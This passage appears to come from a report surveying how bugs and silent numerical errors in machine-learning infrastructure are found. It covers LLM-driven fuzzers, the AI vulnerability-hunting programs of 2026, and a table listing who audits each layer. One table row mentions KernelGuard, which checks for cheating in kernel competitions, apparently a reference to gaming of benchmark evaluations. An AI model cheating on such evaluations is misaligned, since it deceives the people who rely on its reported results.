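GPU-Fuzz and NNSmith, an older fuzzer, appear to complement each other. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, NNSmith reported an average of 296 bugs, mostly numerical mismatches, and GPU-Fuzz reported 106, including 26 serious memory errors. These are probably counts of failed tests, many caused by the same bug, since GPU-Fuzz found only 13 distinct new bugs in the whole study.

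The fuzzer built by Zhang and colleagues looks for a wider range of silent bugs. A language model reads an old bug report and works out what went wrong and how to recognize it. The fuzzer then finds functions that do a similar job, and the language model writes a test for the same mistake in each. Finally, a language model reviews the test and its result to remove false alarms. Each test has its own definition of a correct answer, so the fuzzer could find bugs that a comparison between a CPU and a GPU would miss.

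The fuzzer found 79 new bugs in three frameworks. Of these, 48 were crashes, and the 31 silent bugs were all in PyTorch. Silent bugs here include slow performance and misleading messages as well as wrong calculations. One old report the researchers used as a model concerned functions that unexpectedly changed a global setting, such as whether PyTorch records the information it needs for gradients. Twelve bugs received CVEs, so anyone who followed only the CVE catalogue would have missed the other 67.

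For *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) read 849 problem reports about DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI rather than testing the software. Almost a quarter of the reports concerned installing or importing the software. Choosing compatible versions solved 37% of the problems, and adjusting the distributed features and communication settings solved 32%.

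The study's results may make distributed training look safer than it is. The study focused on users' difficulties, so it excluded any report whose solution was a change to the framework's own code. A bug like the one in the BLOOM run, which was in DeepSpeed's optimizer, would not have qualified. The study is useful to someone setting up a training job, but it doesn't estimate how many silent errors these frameworks contain.

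### AI-driven searches in 2026

AI has made it much cheaper to look for flaws, and two large programs began searching open-source software in 2026. In June, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, in which AI models look for vulnerabilities and security engineers review the results before maintainers have to deal with them (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). According to Trail of Bits, each selected project gets a week of an engineer's time, including help with repairs.

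Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week the program found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 code changes to 19 projects. By late October, the program had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and maintainers had merged 466 fixes. vLLM is the only machine learning library in the public list of issues on the Trail of Bits page.

Many of the vLLM reports concern requests that could make a server use too much memory or computing time. Others directly concern integrity. Seven describe vLLM ignoring the exact version of a model's files or code that the user had specified, at least for some of the files, so a team could have reviewed one version and run parts of another. Trail of Bits rated four of these medium severity and three low. Another report describes one request's data overwriting another's, and one describes a padding value that the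 software treated as a token number. The list includes reports that maintainers later closed, so not every entry is necessarily a real flaw.

Anthropic's larger program had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and developers had patched 629 of them, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of the AI's findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. The AI produces findings faster than people can review them, so most of its nearly 38,000 findings were still unreviewed.

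No machine learning framework appears among the findings that Anthropic has published in detail. This is only weak evidence that the AI didn't search any, because Anthropic hides a project's name until the disclosure period ends, and most entries were still hidden. The published ones include ImageMagick and libvips, which programs can use to prepare images for training. NVIDIA is a partner in the program, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, and could use the AI on closed-source libraries that outsiders can't read.

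Both programs were designed to find security flaws, but AI can also look for arithmetic errors. Lebar's agents wrote a fuzzer that found compiler errors within days, and another Anthropic team's agent found incorrect results in NumPy and SciPy. No one seems to have searched for silent errors across machine learning software on anything like the scale of these two programs.

### AI developers and outside evaluators

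The companies that train models run the most thorough checks for wrong results. ByteDance runs AEGIS throughout its training jobs, and Amazon's engineers compared whole training steps across three frameworks. These companies pay for the work because a bad run wastes their money. They also decide what to publish, so outsiders mostly learn about cases that made a good paper or that customers had already noticed, such as when Anthropic's models produced wrong tokens.

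Independent evaluators usually test what a model can do and how it behaves. They sometimes also check the evaluation code, as METR did with KernelBench. But no risk report from an AI developer or published assessment by an outside evaluator appears to describe an inspection of the kernels, compilers and numerical libraries that a model runs on. Developers and evaluators may do this work without publishing it, since much of the software and many of the agreements are confidential.

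An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service also depends on the developer's software. This was true of anyone who tested Haiku 3.5 during the compiler fault. Running the same weights on different software would be a better check, but it requires access to the weights.

Government bodies have mostly helped by paying for audits, as the Sovereign Tech Agency does, and by publishing warnings about known flaws, as INCIBE did for PyTorch's restricted loader.

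### Coverage by layer

The table lists a recent public audit or test for each layer. No commissioned audit of a tokenizer or a training data loader appears to be public, so those rows list work by maintainers and users.

| Layer | Who looks | Recent public audit or test | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Maintainers, chip vendors, academic testers | ExecuTorch audit, 2026 | Dangerous code patterns, but not the correctness of every kernel |
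| Compilers | Maintainers, chip vendors, academic testers | Lebar's fuzzing, May 2026 | Whether NVIDIA's and AMD's compilers changed what test programs did |
| Numerical libraries | Maintainers, AI companies | GitHub's program, February 2026 | Security at SciPy and pandas |
| Distributed training | Maintainers, AI developers, academic testers | Study of 849 problem reports, 2025 | Users' problems that needed no change to the framework |
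| Tokenizers | Maintainers, users | Transformers' comparison script, March 2026 | Differences between two tokenizers on multilingual text and code |
| Data loaders | Maintainers, users | Pärnamaa's survey, 2021 | Repeated random numbers in public projects |
| Model files | Hugging Face and its partners, security companies | Düzgün's scan, November 2026 | Chat templates and hidden data, but not altered weights |
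| Evaluation code | Benchmark developers, METR, academic testers | KernelGuard, 2026 | Cheating in three kernel competitions |
| Package sites | Site operators, Trail of Bits, OSTIF | PyPI's second audit, April 2026 | The site's own code, but not the packages on it |
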